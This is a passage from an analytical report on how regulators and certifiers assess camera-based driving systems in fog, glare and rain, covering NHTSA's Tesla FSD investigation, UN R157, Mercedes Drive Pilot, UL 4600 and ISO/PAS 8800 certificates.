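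Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes had it been installed at the time, which leaves six in which it would have made no difference. Even in those three, it might not have prevented the crash, because an earlier warning helps only if the driver reacts.

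The nine crashes are not enough to estimate how often the system fails, because they leave out drives on which it warned correctly and drives on which it failed to warn but nothing was in the way. NHTSA has asked for FSD's monthly mileage but not for a breakdown by visibility, so the mileage figures will not give a crash rate for glare, fog and dust.

NHTSA believes crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no reports, so the case depends mainly on crashes that Tesla or the media reported.

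A company that searches its crash records for cases in which the car registered poor visibility will also miss the most relevant ones, in which the car failed to register it. NHTSA has not said that Tesla searched this way, but its 2026 definition of a relevant crash explicitly includes conditions that someone identified only afterwards, whereas its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) mentioned only detection by the vehicle and allegations by consumers.

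### The evidence NHTSA requested

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, many with long lists of sub-questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) cites a US statute that lets the agency investigate possible safety defects and demand answers. If Tesla does not answer fully, it can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

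NHTSA's letter to Tesla does not mention ISO 21448. The agency is applying US defect law to cars already on the road, whereas the authorities that approve automated lane keeping check a system before sale. An update that makes warnings earlier is an ordinary design measure under ISO 21448, but under US law it may amount to the remedy for a defect. NHTSA therefore asks Tesla to state for each relevant change whether it intends to file a recall and, if not, why.

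Many of the questions still match the standard's concepts. The table pairs some of these questions with concepts on the same subject and shows how far an invariance test could help answer them.

| Evidence requested | Related concept in ISO 21448 | Use of an invariance test |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions that FSD recognises and keeps driving in | Acceptable response to a triggering condition | Can check that the driving output stays stable |
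| Conditions in which it hands over to the driver | Functional restriction and handover | Unsuitable, because the output must change |
| Conditions it cannot recognise | Functional insufficiency of the monitoring | Can suggest candidates, but cannot complete the list |
| Time from obscured view to warning | Fallback by the driver | None |
| Detection and classification distances | Performance insufficiency | Shows a change, but not whether the distance is sufficient |
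| Definition of a "regression" | Verification after a change | None for the definition |
| Material on "Radar Saves Us" | Knowledge of an insufficiency | None |

In the letter, NHTSA uses "triggering conditions" to mean conditions that set off the degradation detection, whereas ISO 21448 uses the term for conditions that set off a hazardous reaction. The dangerous cases for FSD are conditions that cause a hazardous reaction without setting off the detection, such as glare that hides a stopped car but does not produce a warning.

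### Recognised and unrecognised conditions

An engineer could test FSD in conditions where it keeps driving by adding light haze to recorded drives and comparing the planned path with the original. A path that barely changes supports Tesla's decision to keep the system engaged, provided that the original path was right and the haze is realistic.

Once the fog is thick enough to require a handover, a stable output is a failure. A better rule compares two strengths of fog:

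W( T_s(x) ) ≤ W( T_t(x) ) whenever s < t

W is the level of warning, for example 0 for none, 1 for a visual alert and 2 for a visual and audible alert. The rule means that thicker fog must not lead to a weaker warning. A system that never warns also satisfies the rule, so the test must also specify a fog density at which a warning is required.

Conditions that the system cannot recognise are the hardest part of the request, since Tesla can list only those it has already found. An invariance test of the degradation detection alone would miss the alleged defect, because a function that outputs "no problem" in both clear air and dense fog would pass.

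Comparing the planned path with the degradation output is more useful. Engineers can search for recordings in which added glare greatly changes the planned path but leaves the degradation output the same. Each one is a possible case of unrecognised degradation, and finding it requires no labelled images. The search still misses cases in which the planned path was already wrong before glare was added, and any condition that nobody thought to add.

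### Time and distance

NHTSA requires Tesla to state how long the system takes to detect an obscured view after it first appears, how long it then takes to determine whether to stay engaged, when it alerts the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages.

At 105 km/h (65 mph), a car covers about 29 metres per second, so it would reach a fog bank that comes into view 200 metres ahead in just under 7 seconds. If the system needs 3 seconds to recognise the fog and another second to issue the alert, the driver has about 3 seconds before entering it. If the system recognises the fog only once the car is inside, the driver gets no warning before entering. Measuring these intervals requires timed recordings and an independent record of when the fog became visible. An invariance test compares outputs and does not measure delay, and Aher's camera monitor measures warning leads in severity rather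 than time.

For each crash, NHTSA asks for the time between the last visibility alert and the impact, and whether the alerts were visual, visual and audible, or not shown to the driver. An alert that was not shown would mean that the car had detected the problem but had not warned the driver. The fault would then lie in the alert strategy, and a better fog detector would not correct it.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks Tesla for the greatest distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. It wants measured parameters such as visibility or fog density where they exist, so Tesla's answers should be more informative than a simulator setting of "33 per cent". With one second to react and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 89 metres to stop from 105 km/h. If the system detects a stopped vehicle only at 80 metres, the car would hit it,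 even if glare leaves that distance unchanged. An invariance test would therefore miss the problem, so a robustness test is needed.

### Thresholds and false alarms

The letter names two versions of the degradation detection, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For both, NHTSA asks for the size of the training, validation and test datasets, the number of examples with fog, glare and dust, and ten randomly chosen examples of each condition that triggers the failsafe. These requests concern much the same issues of dataset completeness as ISO/PAS 8800.

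Tesla also has to report the threshold for a warning and four counts: correct warnings, false warnings, missed warnings and cases in which the system was right not to warn. An overall accuracy figure could conceal a dangerous change. Take a test set, with invented figures, of 1,000 degraded and 100,000 clear recordings:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Missed warnings | 50 | 200 |
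| False warnings | 2,000 | 200 |
| Overall accuracy | 98.0% | 99.6% |
| Share of degraded recordings missed | 5% | 20% |

With the higher threshold, the system is more accurate overall and gives drivers 1,800 fewer false warnings, but it misses four times as many cases of real degradation. NHTSA therefore asks about every update since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections, or the needless braking they cause, in poor visibility. It asks in particular whether these updates led to more missed detections.

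### Regressions and "Radar Saves Us"

Tesla often uses "regressions" as a metric in its internal documents, according to NHTSA, which has asked the company for its definition of the term and any earlier versions of that definition. In software testing, a regression is usually something that worked in one version and fails in the next, but Tesla may define it differently.

A regression test, in the usual sense, runs an older and a newer version of the software on the same input, whereas an invariance test runs a single version on altered inputs. A regression test cannot reveal errors that both versions make, such as failing to warn in the same foggy recording. If the older version always dates from after 2021, when Tesla began to remove radar, the tests also cannot reveal anything that the removal made worse. NHTSA has asked for validation work in poor visibility from before and after that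 change.

Tesla submitted a document titled "Radar Saves Us" during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to design changes in the degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The agency wants the internal communications about the document, the supporting technical reports and the test records.

The document's contents are not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) concludes that it almost certainly contains an analysis in which radar detects what cameras miss. The document's title makes this plausible, but it could equally describe a single incident or a proposal that other engineers refuted. Testing the network could not establish what Tesla knew about its cameras' limits, or when. If the supporting records include drives with both sensors, investigators could look for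 vehicles that the radar registered and the cameras did not.

### Alerts and expectations

In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and what studies Tesla did on whether drivers still notice the alert and react. Such a change could slow drivers' responses without affecting the perception software, so the evidence has to come from experiments with people.

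Drivers also need to know when they should not use the system. NHTSA wrote in 2024 that drivers in the first four crashes may not have known they were responsible for choosing the operational design domain. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each is accurate and whether it implies more capability than FSD has. One is a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, saying that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Musk was replying to a post with a video about FSD's difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

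An NHTSA official had already asked Tesla in May 2024 to revisit its communications because they conflicted with its owner's manuals (EnergyCapital, *US safety agency pressures Texas-based Tesla over full self-driving claims, crash concerns*). The manuals and a footnote on Tesla's website tell drivers to supervise the car. ISO 21448 would treat overreliance on the system as misuse that developers have to consider. NHTSA similarly asks Tesla for all the forms of misuse it considered and the countermeasures it took.

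### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021 and introduced the degradation detection at the same time. Musk defended the decision in August 2025 by arguing that additional sensors make a car less safe when they conflict. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he wrote in a post quoted by Electrek (2025).

Suppose, with invented figures, that in strong glare a camera misses 50 per cent of stopped vehicles and a radar independently misses 10 per cent. A car that brakes when either sensor reports a vehicle misses 5 per cent. A car that brakes only when both do misses 55 per cent, which is worse than using the camera alone. But the first rule also makes the car brake for either sensor's false alarms, such as a radar echo from a manhole cover.

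The car could rely more on radar in glare and more on the camera in clear weather, but it would have to detect the glare, which is the function NHTSA suspects of failing. Disagreement between the sensors can help, because a radar echo where the camera shows an empty road is a reason to check the camera. Sensor conflict is therefore a much better reason to combine the sensors carefully than to leave out the second one.

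In private messages to Electrek's editor, Musk was less categorical. He accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed and that ordinary radar added more noise than information. Electrek replies that high-resolution imaging radar is now widely available. Srikanth Thirumalai, an executive at the robotaxi company Waymo, takes the opposing view to Musk and considers lidar and radar important to safety "under all conditions" (Mathews, 2025, *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*). Both companies are defending their own products, and neither statement is a test result. Radar does not guarantee detection, since at least one of the cars that failed to brake for reflective strips in the IIHS study had it.

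Tesla claimed on an earnings call in April 2025 that "direct photon counting" eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that closed the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description of this capability, the hardware and software versions that use it, and all tests in reduced visibility. It has also asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether photon counting would have improved detection.

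The name suggests that the network uses the sensor's brightness readings instead of a processed picture, which could help in some cases. Suppose a sensor records brightness from 0 to 4,095, and the processing turns every reading above 3,000 into pure white. A car at 3,200 in front of a sky at 3,600 disappears from the picture but remains distinguishable in the original readings. If glare pushes both above 4,095, the sensor records 4,095 for both, and software cannot recover the difference.

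Fog and dust are a different problem from glare because they scatter light before it reaches the lens. Finer sensor readings may preserve a faint outline, but they cannot restore light that never arrived. To test the claim about glare, testers would have to change the sensor readings or use a real light source, because adding a bright patch to a finished picture would not show the benefit.

Tesla has also said it changed the cameras on older vehicles and is working with regulators, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*.

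### Tesla's answers

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. A week earlier, the company asked for more time on eight of the 24 requests, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those eight to 23 September. They included requests on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", regressions, the details of each crash and the updates to reduce false detections. The August deadline still applied to the rest, including the questions on recognised and unrecognised conditions, warning times and detection distances.

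No response from Tesla, recall or decision to close the investigation appears to have become public by early December 2026. Even if Tesla answers fully, its answers may stay confidential. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold the marked parts of its first response permanently, arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own technology. For a later response, *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that no public version exists because the confidentiality request covers all of it. If Tesla requests the same treatment again, NHTSA may learn how far FSD can detect objects in fog while owners and outside researchers do not.

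## Automated lane keeping: what approval authorities check

NHTSA's defect investigation concerns cars that Tesla has already sold. Many other countries require a manufacturer to get approval from an authority before it can sell a car that drives itself on motorways. The rules are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), or R157, which covers automated lane keeping systems. These steer, accelerate and brake within a lane while the driver does something else but stays ready to take over. They may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

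R157 has been in force since 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. The original version limited speed to 60 km/h. The current version, which took effect in January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safe stopping place. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists four later supplements. According to their summaries, none changes the rules on detection range or weather.

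"Operational safety" in the regulation is very close to SOTIF and means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies such as missed detections, from disturbances such as fog, rain, shadows and sunlight, and from foreseeable misuse. Risk is unreasonable if it is higher overall than with a competent and careful human driver.

### Detection range and speed

The manufacturer declares how far ahead the system can detect other road users, and this distance limits the speed for which the system can get approval. R157 sets the minimum ranges on the assumption that the car brakes at 5 m/s². The last two columns of the table follow from that assumption.

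| Maximum speed | Minimum detection range | Braking distance at 5 m/s² | Time left before braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 28 m | 1.1 s |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 49 m | 0.5 s |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 77 m | 0.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130 m | 0.5 s |

At 80 km/h and above, the system has about half a second to confirm a detection and start braking. That leaves little time to wait for several detections in a row, which is the usual way to filter out false ones.

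R157 defines detection range as the distance at which the system can "reliably recognise a target", allowing for wear over the vehicle's lifetime, but gives no figure for "reliably". The technical service, the organisation that carries out or witnesses the approval tests, measures the range on a track. One test uses a pedestrian dummy standing at the outer edge of the neighbouring lane. The measured distance must be at least the declared one, but R157 does not set the number of runs. As with the stop-sign detector, showing a detection rate of at least 95 per cent with 95 per cent confidence would take 59 runs without a miss.

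The system must also be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed it selects. If its detection range or the road's grip falls, it must lower its maximum speed. For example, if fog reduces the range to 60 metres and braking starts after half a second, the car can drive at up to about 80 km/h on a dry road. On a slippery road where it can brake at only 3 m/s², the limit falls to about 63 km/h. The simulated stop-sign tests by Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road stopping distance even in rain, which would not satisfy this rule.

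### Refusing to start, slowing down and handing over

R157 requires strategies to detect and compensate for environmental conditions that reduce the detection range. It gives three examples: preventing activation, switching the system off and returning control to the driver, and reducing speed when visibility is too low. The manufacturer describes its strategies and the authority assesses them.

R157 sets no limit for fog density or rainfall. This is reasonable, because the same fog affects a camera and a radar differently, and the danger depends on how far the car can still detect an obstacle. Without a common limit, though, two manufacturers can set very different weather limits and both gain approval.

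The system may start only if environmental conditions allow it to operate and its self-check passes. If either requirement is no longer met, the system must immediately ask the driver to take over. R157 classes bad weather as an "unplanned event", for which the system must make the request as soon as it detects the event. The request must become more urgent within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car brakes to a standstill in a minimum risk manoeuvre, which may begin no earlier than 10 seconds after the first request unless there is a severe failure.

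In those 10 seconds, a car travelling at 95 km/h covers 264 metres. Braking at 4 m/s², the normal maximum for this manoeuvre, takes another 87 metres. A car that recognises a fog bank only on entering it could therefore drive itself through about 350 metres of fog. It can shorten this distance by slowing down during the handover, and would have to in dense fog. A manufacturer that excludes fog from the ODD still has to show that the car can drive safely in it for at least 10 seconds.

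### Checking for blocked sensors

R157 requires the system to check continuously for failures and to confirm its detection range, for example by detecting at least one object at or beyond the declared distance after the car starts.

This check would reveal a camera covered in ice before the system switches on, but only if there is something to detect. On an empty road, a clean sensor and a blocked one may both detect nothing. A single distant detection shows only that the sensor worked at that moment. Mud can cover it a minute later, so the system also needs other evidence, such as a vehicle ahead that suddenly disappears from one sensor's data but not from another's.

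The manufacturer must document how the car stays safe when temperature, dust, water or packed ice affects the system, and provide evidence that wear and ageing do not reduce the detection range below the required minimum. Under another provision, a single perception malfunction without a failure "should not induce" a hazardous event. In ISO 21448 terms, this concerns single-point insufficiencies, such as one camera missing a stopped car in low sun. "Should" is weaker than the "shall" that R157 uses for most requirements, but the manufacturer still has to demonstrate its design strategy.

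The authority checks the response to faults by simulating a failure in at least one unit. It does not check several simultaneous failures, so the manufacturer's own analysis has to cover cases such as slush on both the camera and the radar.

### The safety audit

Much of the evidence on weather is in the documents the manufacturer submits for the audit. These must list every variable the system senses, its working range and its effect on the system's behaviour. They must also state the limits of the ODD and the situations in which the driver has to take over.

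The manufacturer must support its safety concept with a hazard analysis. R157 lists systems-theoretic process analysis, the method used in the US highway study, as one option. The authority must confirm that the analysis covers situations within the ODD where the system may misinterpret its surroundings. The authority also examines the test plans, results and acceptance criteria.

R157 requires a comparison with manually driven vehicles both on overall risk and in each safety-relevant scenario. The scenario comparison matters for rare conditions. A system could pass the overall comparison by performing well in clear weather, yet fail the scenario comparison because it is more dangerous than a human driver in low sun.

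The authority spot-checks selected hazards rather than repeating the whole analysis. It checks whether the argument is understandable and logical and whether the developers have put it into practice. The manufacturer keeps the detailed confidential analyses but must open them for inspection. The result therefore depends heavily on whether an assessor thinks to ask about a particular hazard, such as sunlight reflecting off a wet road.

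Assessors must be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448, although ISO/PAS 21448 covers automation only up to Level 2 and automated lane keeping is Level 3. R157 does not require the manufacturer to comply with either document, but an assessor trained in them is likely to look for the analyses they describe.

### Tests on the track and on the road

On the track, the car has to avoid stationary vehicles, motorcycles, pedestrians and blocked lanes. It must follow a vehicle that brakes hard and respond when another cuts in. It must also drive over a harmless object such as a manhole cover without emergency braking, so the R157 tests cover false alarms as well as missed obstacles.

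The listed track tests vary targets, speeds and bends, but none specifies rain, fog or glare. The authority may add tests and can artificially bring the car to the limits of its operating range. The manufacturer has to show in the audit that the car remains safe in conditions within the ODD that the track tests don't cover.

Road tests must cover different times of day and light levels and include situations close to the limits of the ODD, such as changes in visibility. Two scenarios are especially relevant to weather:

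| Road scenario | Status in R157 |
|---|---|
| System refuses to start in a city | Mandatory |
| System refuses to start on a suitable road in unsuitable weather or at an unsuitable time of day | Recommended |
| System responds to a change in environmental conditions | Recommended |

If a recommended scenario does not occur during the tests, the manufacturer can supply documents or results from its own tests instead. The authority must still verify that the system starts only within its environmental limits, but it can do so under artificial conditions, so it could approve a car that it has never tested in real fog.

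The road tests are long enough once the car has completed all mandatory scenarios and has driven for 5 hours in heavy congestion and 10 hours in free-flowing traffic, or for 16 hours in total. Even at a constant 130 km/h, a car covers only 2,080 kilometres in 16 hours. If no hazardous event occurs over that distance, the zero-event rule gives 95 per cent confidence only that such events occur no more than about once every 690 kilometres. Such a drive can expose an obvious weakness, but the manufacturer has to show with its own evidence that the risk is low.

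R157 also allows simulation, particularly for scenarios that are difficult to create physically. The manufacturer must show that the simulation is valid for the scenario and that its results match those of physical tests. Simulation must not replace the required track and road tests.

### Drive Pilot: excluding rain and darkness

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot is a Level 3 motorway system with a narrow ODD. It reached the US in late 2023 on the S-Class and the electric EQS, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. Its top speed was 95 km/h in Germany and 60 km/h in the US, according to a Mercedes clarification published by Carscoops. It relied on lidar, cameras and high-precision maps and could not engage in rain or at night, according to the news aggregator Particle's *Mercedes Pauses Drive Pilot Level 3, Drops ‘Eyes‑Off’ From Upcoming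 S‑Class Refresh*.

A manufacturer has to prove a shorter detection range if the system's top speed is lower. R157 requires 46 metres at 60 km/h and 150 metres at 130 km/h. Interpolating between the values in its table gives 82.5 metres for a system limited to 95 km/h.

A manufacturer that excludes rain from the system's operating conditions no longer has to show that the system can drive normally in rain. It must instead show that the system detects rain, does not activate in it and hands control to the driver if rain begins during the journey. Detecting rain is usually easier than driving in it. The system may have only a few seconds to detect a stopped car but has minutes to detect a shower, and a separate rain sensor does not depend on the network that detects vehicles.

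Some conditions are much easier to recognise than others. A car can work out from a clock and its position when the sun sets and whether a low sun is straight ahead. The optical sensor that controls the wipers can measure rain, but it may detect nothing after a shower, while the road is still wet enough to reflect low sun into the camera. To exclude wet roads as well, the car needs another signal, such as spray in the wheel arches. Fog patches are harder still to recognise, because they may begin beyond the range of every sensor.

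An exclusion is only as good as the recognition behind it. Suppose, with invented figures, that it rains for 5 per cent of the time drivers want to use the system, and that the car fails to recognise 2 per cent of that rain. The car then drives itself in rain for one hour in every 1,000. The risk depends on how well it copes during that hour:

| Hazardous events in unrecognised rain | Resulting overall rate |
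|---|---|
| 1 per 10 hours | 1 per 10,000 hours |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 1 per million hours |

The same rain sensor could be adequate in the second case and far too unreliable in the first. To find out which case applies, the manufacturer has to test the system in the condition it has excluded. These tests should concentrate on rain the car fails to recognise. If the car misses mostly light drizzle, the overall risk may be small. Truck spray that blinds the camera without reaching the rain sensor would be much more dangerous.

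Exclusions also make a system less useful. In June 2025, Mercedes-Benz USA announced a software update that made Drive Pilot available in more situations, including some construction zones. Under R157, a manufacturer must notify the authority of every modification to an approved vehicle type, and the authority can require further tests. Dnistran reported in January 2026 that Mercedes had temporarily stopped selling Drive Pilot despite the update.

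heise's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* attributes the decision to a lack of customer interest in a system with a 95 km/h limit and many restrictions, and considers its return in this generation of the S-Class very unlikely. Mercedes now offers a "Level 2++" system, in which the driver remains responsible throughout. According to WardsAuto, the company is also developing a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h), the highest speed R157 allows.

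### Rules for vehicles without a driver

R157 relies on a person who can take over within seconds. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles, which drive without supervision. When fog exceeds such a vehicle's limits, there may be nobody to take over, so the vehicle has to slow down or stop safely by itself. Excluding a condition such as fog therefore requires both a reliable warning and enough remaining perception to find a safe place to stop.

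The EU regulation remains in force. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it on 3 March 2026. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has published guidance on the requirements, with a note on how to provide evidence for them.

The UN has prepared two further sets of rules for automated driving systems in general. One is a global technical regulation, which countries can incorporate into their own law. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the new framework as common safety requirements with a shared validation method.

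The other is a UN type-approval regulation, draft number 185. The forum adopted its text at the same June session, and it covers cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July 2026, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. It will overlap with R157. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal under which R157 would no longer apply to lane keeping systems approved under the new regulation.

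These drafts differ from R157, which sets a table of minimum ranges. A meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs describes them as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on tests with a fixed pass mark. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* also describes a safety case, made up of claims, arguments and evidence. The manufacturer uses it to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk, which has to be true in any weather the vehicle can foreseeably encounter.

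According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft global regulation combines track tests, road tests and simulation. Manufacturers must show that their simulation tools are credible and that they understand the tools' limitations. Authorities judge whether the tests are suitable and can demand demonstrations, audits or more tests. A manufacturer that simulates fog would need to show how closely its effect on the sensors matches that of real fog, and at which densities the two no longer match.

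This approach can cover sensors and conditions that a fixed table would miss, but it gives the authority more to judge. Under R157, the authority can easily see that a detection range of 140 metres is too short for 130 km/h. It is harder to spot a weak argument that fog is rare enough, or that the car always recognises it.

### Where invariance tests fit

R157's technical requirements, audit rules and test specifications do not mention invariance testing, metamorphic testing or ISO/PAS 8800. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024, more than two years after the UN adopted the current version of R157 and the Commission adopted the original EU regulation. A manufacturer can still submit invariance tests as part of its validation results, because R157 allows any testing appropriate for the purpose. It can also submit a voluntary certificate against ISO/PAS 8800, but neither the tests nor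 the certificate replaces the authority's own assessment.

The results must be converted into detection distances to be useful under R157. Suppose a system detects a stopped car at 155 metres in clear air and 145 metres in light haze. It passes an invariance test with a tolerance of 10 metres, but 145 metres is too short for 130 km/h, and by the regulation's table the car should slow to 127.5 km/h. Another system detects the car at 300 metres in clear air and 200 metres in haze. It fails the same test but has more than enough range for 130 km/h.

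A pass with artificial fog would also count for little in the audit without a comparison with real fog.

Invariance tests can also help with excluded conditions if developers apply them to the function that recognises the condition. For example, a rain detector's output must change when rain begins, but should stay the same when the road surface changes from asphalt to concrete or the car ahead is white instead of black. A detector that works only on dark asphalt would fail this test. The manufacturer also has to measure how much real rain the detector misses, because a detector that never reports rain would pass.

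## Independent assessment: UL 4600 and certificates against ISO/PAS 8800

Approval under R157 is required by law, but developers can also choose to pay an independent body to assess their safety evidence. The assessor may use ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 or UL 4600, a US standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision.

### What UL 4600 asks about perception

UL 4600 sets out how to build and evaluate a safety case, also called an assurance argument. The current edition, the third, was published in March 2023. It added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

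UL 4600 lists "prompt elements", topics that developers have to consider. According to its scope statement, a vehicle does not have to operate fully in every listed situation (UL, 2023). Developers have to argue that the risk is acceptable despite these situations. They also have to add other relevant topics, because the lists are not exhaustive.

The scope statement lists several topics that matter for cameras and neural networks. The table gives examples of questions an assessor might ask about each topic, but the wording is not UL's.

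| Topic in the scope of UL 4600 | Possible question about a camera network |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate, incomplete or misleading sensor data | What does the car do if glare hides a pedestrian but the rest of the image looks normal? |
| Biased or incomplete data for training and testing | How many of the night images show people in reflective clothing? |
| Imprecise simulation models | How closely does the added fog match real fog on this camera? |
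| Physical damage to sensors | Does the car notice a scratched lens? |
| New types of object and other changes over time | Who checks whether the network recognises a new kind of scooter? |

The scope statement does not mention brittleness, where a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. An assessor could still raise it under the first topic, since slight sensor noise that makes a network lose a pedestrian counts as inaccurate data. According to the list of changes in the second edition of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), Section 8 contains the detailed requirements for sensors and object tracking.

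Developers may exclude a difficult condition from the ODD, but they have to argue that the exclusion does not itself create an unacceptable risk. UL gives the example of a vehicle not designed for snow. Snow can still start unexpectedly during a trip, so the safety case has to show that the vehicle can stop in its lane despite the snow and provide evidence that this will happen rarely enough where the vehicle operates.

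The second part makes the argument depend on where the vehicle operates. If unexpected snow interrupts one trip in 50,000, and one in 200 of the resulting stops leads to a collision, there would be one collision per 10 million trips. In a town where snow interrupts one trip in 500, the same vehicle would have one collision per 100,000 trips, and the developers would need a new argument.

UL 4600 is less useful for systems that rely on a driver because it does not cover whether a person can supervise the vehicle effectively or take over in time. That question is central to NHTSA's investigation of Tesla.

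### Certificates issued in 2025 and 2026

Several certification companies have begun to issue certificates against ISO/PAS 8800, and TÜV SÜD has issued one against ISO 21448 for emergency braking.

| Date | Issuer | Recipient | Standard | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | DEKRA | MUNIK, a safety technology firm | ISO/PAS 8800 | Development process |
| August 2025 | SGS-TÜV Saar | Geely, a carmaker | ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety process |
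| Reported May 2026 | SGS-TÜV Saar | Synopsys, a chip-design company | ISO/PAS 8800 | A product |
| August 2026 | TÜV Rheinland | Dongfeng, a carmaker | ISO/PAS 8800 | Management processes of its development centre |
| October 2026 | TÜV SÜD | Mobileye, a supplier of driver assistance | ISO 21448 | Development process for emergency braking |

Most of these certificates cover how a company works. According to SGS's *Geely Auto Secures AI Safety Process Certification under ISO/PAS 8800:2024* (2025), auditors examined Geely's "newly established safety process architecture" in several audits during the project and found full compliance. Because the process is so new, there can be little record of how well the resulting networks perform on the road.

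TÜV Rheinland (2026) certified the management processes of Dongfeng's product development and research centre. The announcement says that checking the software alone is not enough, because datasets, models and training can all affect safety. Like the announcements about Geely, it gives no detection rates, weather conditions or thresholds.

TÜV SÜD's certificate for Mobileye relates more closely to weather and light. Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026) reports that the audit covered hazards from the limits of sensors and perception and the real-world conditions in which the system operates, and that the development process complies with ISO 21448. The article gives no test results for rain, fog or darkness. According to Mobileye (2026), TÜV SÜD had also recommended the company's safety management system in March 2026 under the EU rules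 for fully automated vehicles, and this too was a review of processes and responsibilities.

Even a deserved process certificate can provide little information about a particular network. Suppose a company's process requires its engineers to set a minimum detection rate for fog, justify it, test the network against it and record the result. One team sets 95 per cent and another sets 80 per cent for a slower vehicle. Both follow the process, but their networks perform very differently in fog. The certificate gives an outsider reason to believe that both teams ran a fog test, but it doesn't show what rate either network reached.

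A practical reason to certify processes is that networks change quickly. Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025), in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, expect the interval between software changes to shrink from years to months or even weeks. A certificate for one trained network could be out of date before the car goes on sale, whereas a good process applies to each new version.

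Cox (2026), in *Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems*, describes the Synopsys certificate as the first product certification against ISO/PAS 8800 and writes that the document covers verified product behaviour as well as development processes. But "product" can mean many things, and a certificate for a chip design, for example, cannot show that a network running on the chip detects pedestrians in fog.

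### The assessors' commercial interests

Certification companies sell the assessments they announce, and often training for the same standard. SGS-TÜV Saar helped write ISO/PAS 8800, offers consulting and training, and calls Geely a "key partner", according to SGS's *Geely Auto Awarded First Global ISO/PAS 8800:2024 AI Safety Certification* (2025). UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* advertises training, consulting and help finding gaps in compliance. An announcement written to attract customers is weak evidence of how strict an audit was, though these commercial interests don't show that the audit was lenient.

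Companies have made competing claims to the first certification. PR Newswire's *MUNIK Receives DEKRA's First ISO/PAS 8800 Certificate for Automotive AI Safety* (2025), a company press release, announced the "world's first" certification in April. Three months later, SGS announced the world's first certification of AI safety processes. SGS's German branch claimed only that Geely was the first car manufacturer to receive one, which is compatible with MUNIK's claim.

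NVIDIA, which sells computers and software for automated driving, runs its own inspection laboratory. According to NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI*, the lab's reports and certificates are meant to show carmakers that suppliers' components are safe to use with NVIDIA's products. NVIDIA also reports that a US accreditation body has accredited the lab for inspections against standards including ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. The accreditation is evidence of competence, but NVIDIA benefits when more components work with its platform. A carmaker should consider that before treating the lab's report as an outside opinion.

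### No common pass mark

Assessors also have to decide what is good enough, because ISO/PAS 8800 sets no fixed limits. TÜV Rheinland tells potential customers that the document's requirements "are not always clearly defined", though it has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells workshops. Two competent assessors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same fog test.

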